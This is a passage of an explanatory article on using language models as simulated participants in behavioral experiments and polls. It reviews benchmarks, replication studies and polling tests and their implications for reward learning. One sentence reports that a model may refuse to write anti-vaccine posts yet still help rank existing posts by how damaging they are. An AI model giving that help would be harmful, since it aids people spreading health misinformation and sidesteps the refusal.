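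Simulated answers that vary less than human answers can inflate an effect even if the simulator gets the averages right. Researchers often standardize an effect by dividing the difference between conditions by the spread of answers within them. Suppose an apology raises trust by half a point on a seven-point scale, and human answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standardized effect is 0.33. If the simulated answers also rise by half a point but have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the standardized effect is 1.0.

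If the simulator also exaggerates the shift itself, a reward learner will attribute too much of people's choices to their circumstances. Suppose a website labels an option "recommended". People who like the option choose it 90% of the time with or without the label, while people who dislike it choose it 30% of the time with the label and 20% without it. If people are equally likely to like or dislike the option, the probability that someone who chooses it with the label likes it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. A simulator that tripled the label's effect to 30 percentage points would predict that 50% of people who dislike the option choose it, and the learner's estimate would fall to 64%. In the many cases where people showed no effect, the learner would discount their choices because of an influence that may not exist.

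The models did significantly worse on experiments about race, gender and ethics. According to the university's account, they tended to pick ethically "safe" answers even when the prompt told them to ignore social norms. A learner relying on such a model would underestimate how often people give less acceptable answers, and so would infer too much when someone gives one.

According to the same account, the team adapted the study materials when a model missed a concept or kept giving identical answers. Li compares this to highlighting instructions that human participants tend to skim. This is reasonable, but it means the replication rates apply to materials adjusted for the models. Wording can matter a great deal. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to wording that greatly changed the meaning, and the models'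 answers then differed notably from people's. This happened even with Centaur, the model trained on human experiments.

### Tests on well-established effects

A failed replication is hard to interpret if the original finding was a fluke. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tried to avoid this problem by scoring only hypotheses that later human research supports. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, rebuilds 12 studies of individual judgment, strategic games and social psychology, and scores 45 hypotheses. Later studies had tested the same or nearly the same comparison for 21 of these hypotheses and had confirmed the broader effect for the other 24.

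The team tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Many were small or inexpensive versions, so the results are weaker evidence about the largest models. The team prompted each model in four ways: with no persona, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with demographic details added to that instruction, and with an invented life story added to both. They simulated 6,588 participants for each combination of model and prompt.

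The first score measures whether the simulated and human data support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the team calculates how probable the human data make a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect, and does the same with the simulated data. Writing h for the human probabilities and a for the simulated ones, the chance that the two agree is

h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀.

Suppose the human data make a positive effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely, while the simulated data make them 10% and 90% likely. The score is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.14. Simulated data that left all three conclusions equally likely would score 0.33.

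The second score compares the sizes of the effects. It is 1 if every simulated effect matches the human one exactly, and 0 if the errors are as large as they would be for two unrelated sets of effects. Even a perfect simulator would score somewhat below 1 by chance, so the team calculated what a rerun of the human studies would score if the published results were exactly true.

| | Lowest of 40 combinations | Highest of 40 combinations | Rerun of the human studies |
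|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Same effect size | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Among the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Overestimates were more common than underestimates, as in Cui's replication, but shrinking every effect by the same factor would not fix the errors. GPT-5 Nano's simulated effects had about the right average and spread, but their correlation with the human effects was only about 0.30.

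One of the rebuilt studies asks whether a company chairman who knowingly caused a side effect did so intentionally. In the human sample, 82% said yes when the side effect was harmful, but only 23% did when it was helpful. The median figures across the simulations were 95.7% and 0%. The simulations exaggerated a real human tendency, so a reward learner using a typical one would assign zero probability to an answer that nearly a quarter of people gave.

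Better descriptions of the participants did not solve this. Telling the models to act as a human slightly lowered the average score for reaching the same conclusion. Demographic details raised it by 0.034, and life stories made almost no further difference on average, because they helped with some hypotheses and hurt with others. None of these average changes was clearly different from zero once the team allowed for the small number of studies. Drawing each simulated participant at random from one of the ten models seemed more promising. The mixture beat nine of the ten models on each score, though its advantage on the first score could also be due to chance.

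Some disagreement between simulations and people could come from the way researchers rebuild a study. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), by much of the same team, addresses this with a tool for turning a published study into a program. Its Show command presents information to participants, its Ask command collects their answers, and ordinary code handles the rest, such as assigning conditions or calculating the result of a round. Twelve social scientists each used the tool to rebuild a study they knew well. In the process, they reviewed 98 issues, about eight per study, that the software had flagged as missing, unclear or contradictory information.

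The tool does not measure how closely simulated participants match people, and its creators say simulations cannot replace human evidence. But it does let a researcher ask a question partway through a study without influencing later answers, by keeping the exchange out of the simulated participant's memory. This is difficult to do with people.

### Biased preferences and rational beliefs

A replication rate combines very different kinds of human behavior. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separate two of them in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Six of their questions are about preferences, such as how people weigh a gain against a loss or a reward now against one later, and ten are about beliefs, such as how likely people think an event is.

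One preference question has two parts. In the first, the participant receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the participant receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the participant ends up with $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first part and gamble in the second.

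The team asked 12 models each question 100 times. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and were released between 2022 and 2024. The team classified an answer as rational if it fitted standard economic theory, and as human-like if it was irrational in the way most common among people. In the largest recent model from each family, preferences tended to be human-like and beliefs tended to be rational.

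| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The two patterns strengthened as models improved. The older Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Across the four families, newer and larger models gave fewer rational answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. However, larger models did not give significantly more human-like answers about preferences than smaller models of the same generation.

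Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings may make models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power may help models find the statistically correct answer. The first conjecture fits poorly with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting human responses, although the two teams measured different things.

"Human-like" is also a generous label, because it only requires matching the most common human answer. For the four models in the table, all 100 answers fell into the same category in 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question. A human sample would normally be split. The match also may not carry over to other versions of a question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched preference between gains and losses, as people do, in every run of the question about $1,000 and $2,000. In HumanStudy-Bench,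 which used newer models and different problems, most simulations preferred the certain option under both wordings.

A forecasting task produced a more detailed comparison. The models saw a chart of 40 past values of a series in which each value depended partly on the one before:

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ρ measures how much of each movement carries over to the next value, and ε is random noise. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect a high value to be followed by more high values. Three small models made the same mistake. Their larger counterparts were close to correct when forecasting one step ahead, but made the mistake at five steps. Telling them more about how the series worked made their one-step forecasts more biased, whereas the same information had made no difference to people.

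Reward learning has to separate preferences from beliefs because every choice depends on both. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in a row and someone pays extra to bet on tails because they think tails is due. The four models in the table answered the question about this fallacy correctly in every run. If a simulator assumed that people know the odds too, a learner would have to explain the bet some other way, perhaps by inferring that this person enjoys gambling or likes tails. The learner would then be mistaking a false belief for a preference, and an assistant might help the person place more bets.

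### Crowds that know too much

Aher and colleagues report the clearest case of a model being too capable to imitate people. In their other experiments, larger models were better simulators, which is the usual result. In their version of Milgram's obedience study, for example, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the last shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. Milgram had so few participants that this gap could easily be due to chance.

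The team's last experiment tested the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's combined estimate to be more accurate than most of its members' estimates. In a famous example from 1907, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight. The median was within 1% of the true weight, even though the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues asked for simulated estimates of ten quantities, such as the number of bones in an adult human. Five questions came from a study with 52 people, and the team wrote the other five.

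With three of OpenAI's newest models at the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer was exactly right and the middle half of the answers were identical. Most simulated participants correctly answered, for example, that aluminum melts at 660 degrees Celsius. The simulation had lost the individual errors that make the crowd worth studying, and checking only the median would not reveal this.

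Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. Earlier GPT models did not seem to have the problem, so the researchers suggest that post-training meant to make models more truthful may have caused it. That is plausible but unproven, since the newer models differed in other ways too. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. The child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts this to 166 days.

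A simulator that assumes people know the facts would mislead a reward learner whenever they act on wrong information. For example, someone may choose a six-mile trail over a three-mile one because they think it is only two miles long. If the simulator assumes they know the true distances, the learner will infer that they like long walks. More knowledgeable models will not necessarily be better simulators, because a simulator has to predict what a particular person doesn't know.

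### Having a bias and predicting it

A model can predict that people have a bias without having it itself, just as a casino manager can profit from the gambler's fallacy without sharing it. Bini's team mostly tested whether models have the biases. They asked the models to choose without naming anyone to imitate, so a rational answer doesn't show that the model would mispredict people's choices. Aher's team asked what named participants would estimate, so the models' perfectly accurate answers were bad predictions of what people would say.

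A model can describe how people behave without behaving like them. DeepSeek-R1 made one-rupee offers in the ultimatum game despite recalling that people often reject low offers. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This doesn't show that GPT-4 would have behaved like the participants, and the correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects were the right size.

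Bini and colleagues found that giving models an accurate description of human biases did not help them avoid those biases. They had GPT-4o summarize a classic paper on how people misjudge risky choices, then gave the summary to all 12 models with an instruction to be rational and avoid those mistakes. On three questions about such choices, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and the share of human-like ones rose by about 20.

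Personas blur the distinction between choosing and predicting, because a model that answers as someone else is predicting that person's choice. When Bini's team told the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors, the share of rational answers to the preference questions fell by 3.9 percentage points, but answers to the belief questions did not change significantly. The models may have been unable to predict investors' false beliefs, or they may not have interpreted the instruction as a request to reproduce them. A cleaner test would be to ask the same model both what it would choose and what share of people would choose each option.

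Reward learning needs accurate predictions of human behavior, so a model's own bias helps only if it appears in the same situations as the human bias, at the same strength and in the same share of cases. The bias can also do harm if the same model interprets the evidence. For example, people often neglect base rates, meaning that they give too little weight to how common something was to begin with. An observation model should predict this mistake, but the learner must not make it when combining the prediction with its prior, or it will underweight how common each preference is.

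## Can they predict experiments whose results they have not seen?

Famous experiments are a poor test of a simulator because their results may be in its training data, and researchers want simulators mainly to predict experiments that nobody has run yet. Predicting new cases also matters in reward learning, because an assistant that infers preferences from a user's choices will mostly face situations that no one has studied.

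Contamination is a matter of degree, since a model may have been trained on the paper itself, a newspaper article about it, or many earlier studies of the same question. Learning from earlier studies is legitimate, and human experts do it too, but a model that correctly predicts a new study of an old question may not do as well on a new question.

### Testing for memory

The most direct test is to compare a model's accuracy on experiments published before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, with its accuracy on experiments published later or not at all. If the model was relying on memory, it should be less accurate on the later and unpublished experiments.

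Some information can still leak into the training data. Drafts and conference talks often circulate long before publication. Many researchers also preregister their studies, posting their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. A model that has read the hypothesis could do fairly well just by assuming that the researchers were right. The test also expires, because the next model will have a later cutoff. Some teams train models directly on past experiments, as in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), so they have to keep the test experiments out of that data as well.

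Another approach is to change a known experiment so that the remembered answer is wrong. Gao's team did this with the 11–20 money request game, and GPT-4 played one of the variants exactly as it had played the original. Simulated players did better in a study described in Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025), a blog post that quotes the study's abstract. The researchers built the players using human data from a few "seed" games, then tested them on 1,500 games drawn at random from a larger population. On average, the players predicted human choices better than game theory did, and better than models that weren't given the human data. On a small, separate set of new games, they also predicted choices better than the most relevant published human data did. This shows that a simulator can extend human data to new games, but not that a model could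 predict choices in those games from its training text alone.

Researchers can also use new questions. In 2026, a team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires. One drew on the personality disorders in the DSM-5, a widely used manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and the other on astrology books. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports that the model predicted people's answers before anyone had filled in the questionnaires. The predictions came close to both the average answers and the correlations between questions, according to *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 台灣產經新聞網.

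The astrology questionnaire is the more informative of the two. Traits that astrologers assign to the same element, such as fire, did not tend to occur together in the human answers. GPT-4's predictions were close to the human data here too, so it was probably doing more than repeating astrology books. The questions were new, but people have written a lot about traits such as suspicion and trust. The researchers also warn that the model may do worse in other languages and outside Western cultures.

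### Seventy survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard University, and colleagues applied the cutoff test to treatment effects in a paper published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. In such experiments, participants typically read one of several messages and then answer questions about their opinions or intentions.

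The team simulated the experiments with GPT-4, whose training cutoff came before many of the studies were published. They followed a common procedure, which Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes in an article about the paper. The model estimated how imaginary respondents would answer after reading a message from the experiment, and the team compared the answers across conditions.

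The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The team's 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), gives a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different version of the collection, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. In the final paper, the correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the cutoff, and for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download. The results for unpublished studies are good evidence that memorization was not the main reason for GPT-4's success.

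GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This is a harder standard than matching a single forecaster, because pooling cancels out some individual errors. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone, which can happen when people and models make different mistakes. If people overestimate an effect by 3 points and the model underestimates it by 2, the average is off by only half a point.

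Lippert and colleagues found that GPT-4 and 119 experts did almost equally well at predicting the results of a single experiment, but those results can't have been very surprising if both predicted them so well. In a second study, the team recruited forecasters from a university's pool of research participants, and access to a chatbot running on GPT-4 made their forecasts significantly more accurate.

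In Ashokkumar's study, GPT-4 could often tell which of two messages would work better, but it was less accurate about how much better. Its simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

The correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many treatments at once, usually on the same outcome, such as twenty different text messages reminding people to get vaccinated. The treatments may therefore have quite similar effects, which would make them harder to rank. To see why, suppose that each prediction, after correcting for the inflation, equals the true effect plus an unrelated error. If σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is that of the errors, the correlation between predictions and true effects is

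r = σ / √(σ² + e²).

A correlation of 0.85 means that the size of the errors, e, is about 0.62 times the spread of the true effects, σ. If the errors stay the same size but the true effects vary only half as much, the correlation falls to 0.63. If they vary a quarter as much, it falls to 0.37. So a simulator can do very well across varied experiments and still be of limited help in choosing between similar messages, which is often what a researcher wants it for.

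GPT-4's predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, although Bickley notes some differences in accuracy that favored white and Republican samples. Reward learning would need accurate predictions for groups defined by what people want rather than by demographics, and a model can predict the average effect correctly without predicting each of those groups correctly.

In the earlier example, the "recommended" label had no effect on the half of users who liked the option, who chose it 90% of the time, and raised the other half's rate from 20% to 30%. The average effect was 5 percentage points. A simulator could predict this average exactly but assign the whole effect to the wrong half, raising the rate from 90% to 100% among users who like the option and leaving it at 20% among the others. A learner using this simulator would calculate that someone who chooses the labeled option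 has an 83% chance of liking it (1.0 / (1.0 + 0.2)), instead of the correct 75%.

### A failure on less familiar data

In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict results it had not seen, and it did much worse. The results came from a dataset on the explicit and implicit attitudes of 2.3 million people in 34 countries. Explicit attitudes are the ones people report themselves, while implicit attitudes are automatic associations that researchers usually measure through reaction times. For example, someone might say they feel equally positive about gay and straight people but be quicker to associate straight people with good things.

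The country-level results first appeared online after the models' training cutoff. The team had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make 60 predictions in all about how countries would differ in their attitudes to sexuality and age, and in how strongly people associate men with science and women with the liberal arts. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the results.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
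|---|---|---|
| Sexuality, explicit | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Sexuality, implicit | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Age, explicit | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Age, implicit | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Gender and science, explicit | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Gender and science, implicit | −0.04 | −0.07 |

With only 34 countries, a correlation between about −0.34 and 0.34 could easily be due to chance. By that standard, the models succeeded only on explicit attitudes to sexuality. On explicit attitudes to age, GPT-4 tended to rank the countries backwards.

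Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models did better on sexuality because people write about it more. Web searches, a database of books and conversations with GPT-4 all indicated that it is the more common topic. In an earlier part of the study, the models had also done well on a subject that their training text covered thoroughly. When the team asked them how strongly pairs of words go together in the culture, they reproduced four gender stereotypes that other researchers had already measured in large collections of text.

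GPT-4 also barely distinguished between what people say and what they automatically associate. Its predictions of explicit and implicit attitudes to sexuality had an average correlation of 0.95 with each other, about as high as the correlation between repeated runs of the same task. In the real data, the two kinds of attitude were not strongly related. A reward learner that used a simulator like this to combine a user's statements with their quick reactions would model the two as agreeing, and so would make wrong inferences about the many people for whom they don't.

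GPT-4 did well in the test by Ashokkumar's team and badly in the one by Lehr's team, probably because the tasks required different kinds of information. The model and the cutoff don't explain the difference, because both teams tested GPT-4 on results it had not seen. In a survey experiment, the prompt contains the message that participants read, and the model has to predict how Americans would react to it. To rank 34 countries by their implicit attitudes to age, it would need information about how people differ between countries, which little of its training text may have covered.

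### What a ranking can and cannot tell a researcher

Simulators can underestimate effects as well as exaggerate them, so researchers can't correct every simulator by halving its predictions. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, published in August 2026, used thousands of A/B tests, in which a website shows different versions of a headline to different visitors and counts the clicks. The company asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how often a typical user would click on each headline. The predicted effects were 39% of the size of the real ones, and halving them would have reduced this to about 20%.

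*LLMs in the Lab* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on a math reasoning task and a social judgment task. All three reproduced the direction of the human effects, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the human data. How to correct a model's estimates therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, and working it out requires at least some human results. The same would be true in reward learning, where overestimating or underestimating an effect would distort how much of a choice the learner attributes to circumstances rather than preferences.

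A ranking can still save a lot of money. A charity with 40 draft appeals and the budget to test five could simulate responses to all 40 and test only the top five on people. Even if the best appeal is not among them, the top five will probably be better on average than five picked at random. Ashokkumar's team examined this use, along with pilot testing (a small trial before the main study) and choosing which published findings most need replication.

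The charity should not trust the predicted size. Suppose a reminder letter must raise vaccination by at least 2 percentage points for a clinic to break even. If a simulator predicts 3 points but exaggerates effects by a factor of two, the real effect would be 1.5 points and the clinic would lose money. The problem gets worse when a researcher picks the best of many candidates, because the simulator is likely to have overestimated the treatment it ranks highest. Some treatment will also rank first even if none of them works. This is a real risk, since the models in Cui's replication usually produced a significant effect where people had shown none.

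Rankings can also help people who want to do harm. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set. He also warns that companies can change or retire models like GPT-4 without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

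Simulated pilots can also be useful when researchers don't trust their predictions. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for flaws in a study's design. It creates 50 varied personas, has a model reason through each question as each persona, and searches the reasoning for signs that the personas understood the question differently. It then suggests corrections, which the researcher can accept or reject.

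One draft survey asked how often people had encountered content made with AI in the past month. Simulated participants who knew little about AI tended to answer "rarely" because they doubted they would recognize it, while those who knew more answered "often". The answers therefore depended on how much AI content people could recognize as well as how much they saw. The tool suggested asking about content people *believed* was made with AI.

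For this purpose, the simulated answers don't have to match human ones, because an ambiguous question needs rewriting however the ambiguity was found. Hazra and colleagues found that the tool produced useful criticisms that both a human pilot and an AI review of the design alone had missed. Twelve experienced researchers who tried it on their own studies also found it helpful, but the group was small and the tool's creators ran the test.

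Another survey in the same study asked how much people trusted scientists to provide accurate information. A scientist might take this as a question about their colleagues, while someone who thinks science has become political might take it as a question about politics. Both could choose the same point on the scale, and the distribution of answers would not show that they had interpreted the question differently. Even if a simulator matched that distribution perfectly, a reward learner using it could still infer the same preference from both answers.

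## Can they stand in for the people who answer surveys?

A simulated experiment can estimate an effect correctly even when the simulator is wrong about what people think. Suppose simulated respondents are 10 points too favorable to vaccines both before and after reading a message. The errors cancel when the researcher subtracts one figure from the other, so the estimated effect of the message is correct. In a poll, the 10-point error would remain, because a poll measures the level of opinion itself. The simulated answers usually also have to be accurate for each party, age group and race.

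Pollsters have good reason to want simulated respondents, because only about 0.5–2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview, according to Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. They wrote it for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Several of Verasight's competitors have started to research or sell simulated polls. In an article quoted in Bessette Pitney Text's *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (2026), Michael Dimock, the president of the Pew Research Center, listed simulated polls among the things that made public opinion hard to read before the 2026 midterm elections.

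### Early claims and early doubts

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the term silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They took thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, and turned each person's details into a short description. GPT-3 then predicted how the person had voted, and it was right about 90% of the time. Argyle's team argued that the model's biases differ from group to group much as people's opinions do, so a good description of a person should bring out the views of people like them. They called this property algorithmic fidelity.

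The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the descriptions included party and ideology. A rule that predicted Democrats and Republicans would vote for their own party's candidate would also have been right most of the time.

Other researchers soon found problems. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers with those that 60 demographic groups gave in Pew's surveys. The models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling a model which group to answer for did not close the gap. The models represented some groups especially badly, including people over 65 and widowed people.

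Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, had ChatGPT rate how warmly various people would feel toward social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but the simulated answers varied too little. When the team used the simulated answers to estimate how people's characteristics relate to their ratings, 48% of the relationships differed significantly from the human ones, and nearly a third of those were in the opposite direction, according to *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. Running the same prompt three months later also gave different answers. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) point out in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that researchers have still mostly cited the 2024 paper for its accurate averages.

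A survey also shows which opinions go together. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. One of its measures is the share of variation in answers that a single dimension, such as left versus right, can explain. As the title indicates, the simulated respondents did not reproduce the human pattern. Reward learning depends on this pattern whenever it infers one preference from another. If a simulator overstates how closely opinions are linked, a learner will be too sure that someone who wants lower taxes also wants looser gun laws. The learner will ignore useful evidence if the simulator understates the link.

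### Errors that cancel

The Pew Research Center surveys real people and does not use AI to model public opinion, as Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is*. In September 2026, it published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a large test by Aaron Smith and colleagues of whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. They found that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also depended on which AI model the team used.

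Pew's chapter on overall accuracy, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

A poll can have both of these faults and still produce an accurate national figure. Suppose that a country has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and that 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy.

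| | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Everyone in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Simulator that exaggerates the difference | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Simulator that shrinks the difference | 65% | 35% | 50% |

Both simulators get the national figure, or topline, exactly right, and both are wrong by 15 points about every group. The topline error is the average of the group errors, weighted by the size of each group:

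E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂

Here both weights are 0.5 and the errors are +15 and −15, so E is zero. Adding more simulated respondents would not help, because the errors are within each group.

In reward learning, group opinion would often serve as the prior. Suppose an assistant knows that its user is a Republican and has to judge whether they support the policy. The correct prior is 20%, but the simulator that exaggerates would put it at 5%. The user then saves an article that supporters of the policy save twice as often as opponents do. This should raise the probability that the user supports the policy from 20% to 33%, but an assistant that started at 5% would reach only about 10%. With the exaggerated prior, the assistant would therefore take longest to understand users who disagree with their own group.

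Morris and colleagues found large errors of this kind in their own simulated poll, THESEUS. Averaged over 16 questions, the overall result was off by 6.6 points, but the error was 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The simulation moved each party's answers toward an even split, making Republicans look less conservative and Democrats less liberal than they are. The Pew team found the opposite for demographic groups, whose differences were exaggerated.

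The way Verasight built its respondents may explain part of the difference. Each of its "digital twins" combines a real person's census record with a party, ideology and past vote predicted by statistical models. Verasight fitted a separate model for each of these traits, so some simulated Republicans may have ended up with liberal views or a Democratic voting record, which would pull the party's answers toward the middle. In an earlier, simpler test, Verasight had GPT-4o-mini answer as real respondents and found that the model exaggerated both sides of a question about housing. As with treatment effects, the error can go in either direction, and correcting it would take some human answers from each group.

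### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

THESEUS was Verasight's attempt to build the strongest simulated poll it could. The team drew 1,000 adult citizens from census data and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate their political attitudes. GPT-5.4 received each simulated citizen's profile, along with facts about their local area, and gave a probability for every answer to every question. Finally, the team weighted the sample to match the population, as a pollster would.

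The average error varied widely between questions.

| Question | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Which party to support for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

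The first two results are about as accurate as a real poll of the same size. On a question that divides people evenly, a random sample of 1,000 misses the true figure by about 1.3 points on average, just by chance. But the questions behind both results are also the easiest to simulate. Pollsters have asked them thousands of times, and Morris and colleagues estimate that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in the answers.

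On other questions, people's views depend less on party and more on what they have heard, or whether they have thought about the matter at all. The American operation in Venezuela took place after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the model had no information about how much attention it had received. GPT-3.5 had a similar problem in an earlier experiment, described in an article from Harvard's Ash Center. It matched people fairly well on abortion and the Supreme Court, but its simulated liberals opposed American involvement in Ukraine and its simulated conservatives supported it, the reverse of what real people said. That might have been a reasonable guess before the war.

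The Verasight team tried several ways to reduce the errors. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help, and some made the answers worse. Asking the model to reason through each person's party, ideology, voting history and news habits before answering reduced the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

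Some of the remaining error came from the statistical models that assigned attitudes to the simulated citizens, rather than from the language model. The assigned attitudes missed the real national figures by about 3.6 points on average. A company with better information about its respondents might therefore do better, but it would have to get that information from real people. The 15,000 interviews behind THESEUS would cost around $65,000–70,000.

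Politics may also be the subject that suits language models best. For an earlier study, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited researchers from across the polling industry to submit questions, then put those questions to 2,000 American adults and a matching silicon sample. Across 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology, the simulated share giving each answer was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The team left questions that allowed several answers out of this average because the simulation did so badly on them. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, which presents the data, highlights options chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of simulated respondents.

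People also sometimes have no opinion. In its housing test, Verasight asked whether respondents would prefer to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. GPT-4o-mini got the more popular side wrong and produced almost no "don't know" answers. A reward learner that relied on such a simulator would model everyone as having a view, so it would treat an indifferent person's hesitant or random choice as evidence of what they want, when the best response might be to do nothing or explain the options.

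### Rare groups

Pollsters would especially like to simulate groups that are hard to reach, such as small minorities within a party. In a national poll of 1,000 people, a group making up 1% of the population has only about ten members, too few to draw useful conclusions about the group. A model can simulate ten thousand members, but their answers are only as accurate as the model's information about the group.

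Shor and colleagues tested 18 models, from small ones that run on a personal computer to large commercial ones, by comparing their predictions with real people's answers in the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. The larger commercial models were generally more accurate, and overall, the predictions were better than random guessing. But accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. The team also did not see the kind of improvement between model generations that would suggest the problem is going away. The paper is a draft from January 2026, so it does not cover the newest models.

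The models relied heavily on party to predict a person's views, and much less on anything else in the profile. This works well for a typical Democrat or Republican, but badly for people whose other circumstances suggest different views from their party's. For example, a model that relies mostly on party will tend to give a Black Republican the views of Republicans in general.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that both problems result from the usual way of training language models. Models can misportray a group because online text rarely states who wrote it. A model asked to answer as a blind person, for instance, will draw on what sighted people have written about blindness as well as on what blind people have written themselves. Models can also flatten a group, giving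 it less variety than it really has, because training rewards the most likely text. The researchers compared four models with 3,200 human participants covering 16 demographic identities and found evidence of both problems. Some changes to the prompts and settings reduced the problems but did not remove them.

Flattening and exaggeration can occur together. If every simulated Democrat and Republican gives their party's typical answer, the variety within each party disappears and the gap between the parties grows. In the earlier example, the shift from 80% and 20% to 95% and 5% has both effects.

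This is a serious problem for an assistant that adapts to its user. People often give an assistant personal information so that it will understand them better. If the assistant's simulator treats members of a group as more alike than they are, each new detail may instead make the assistant more confident in a stereotype, which the user will then have to correct with more feedback.

### The order of the facts

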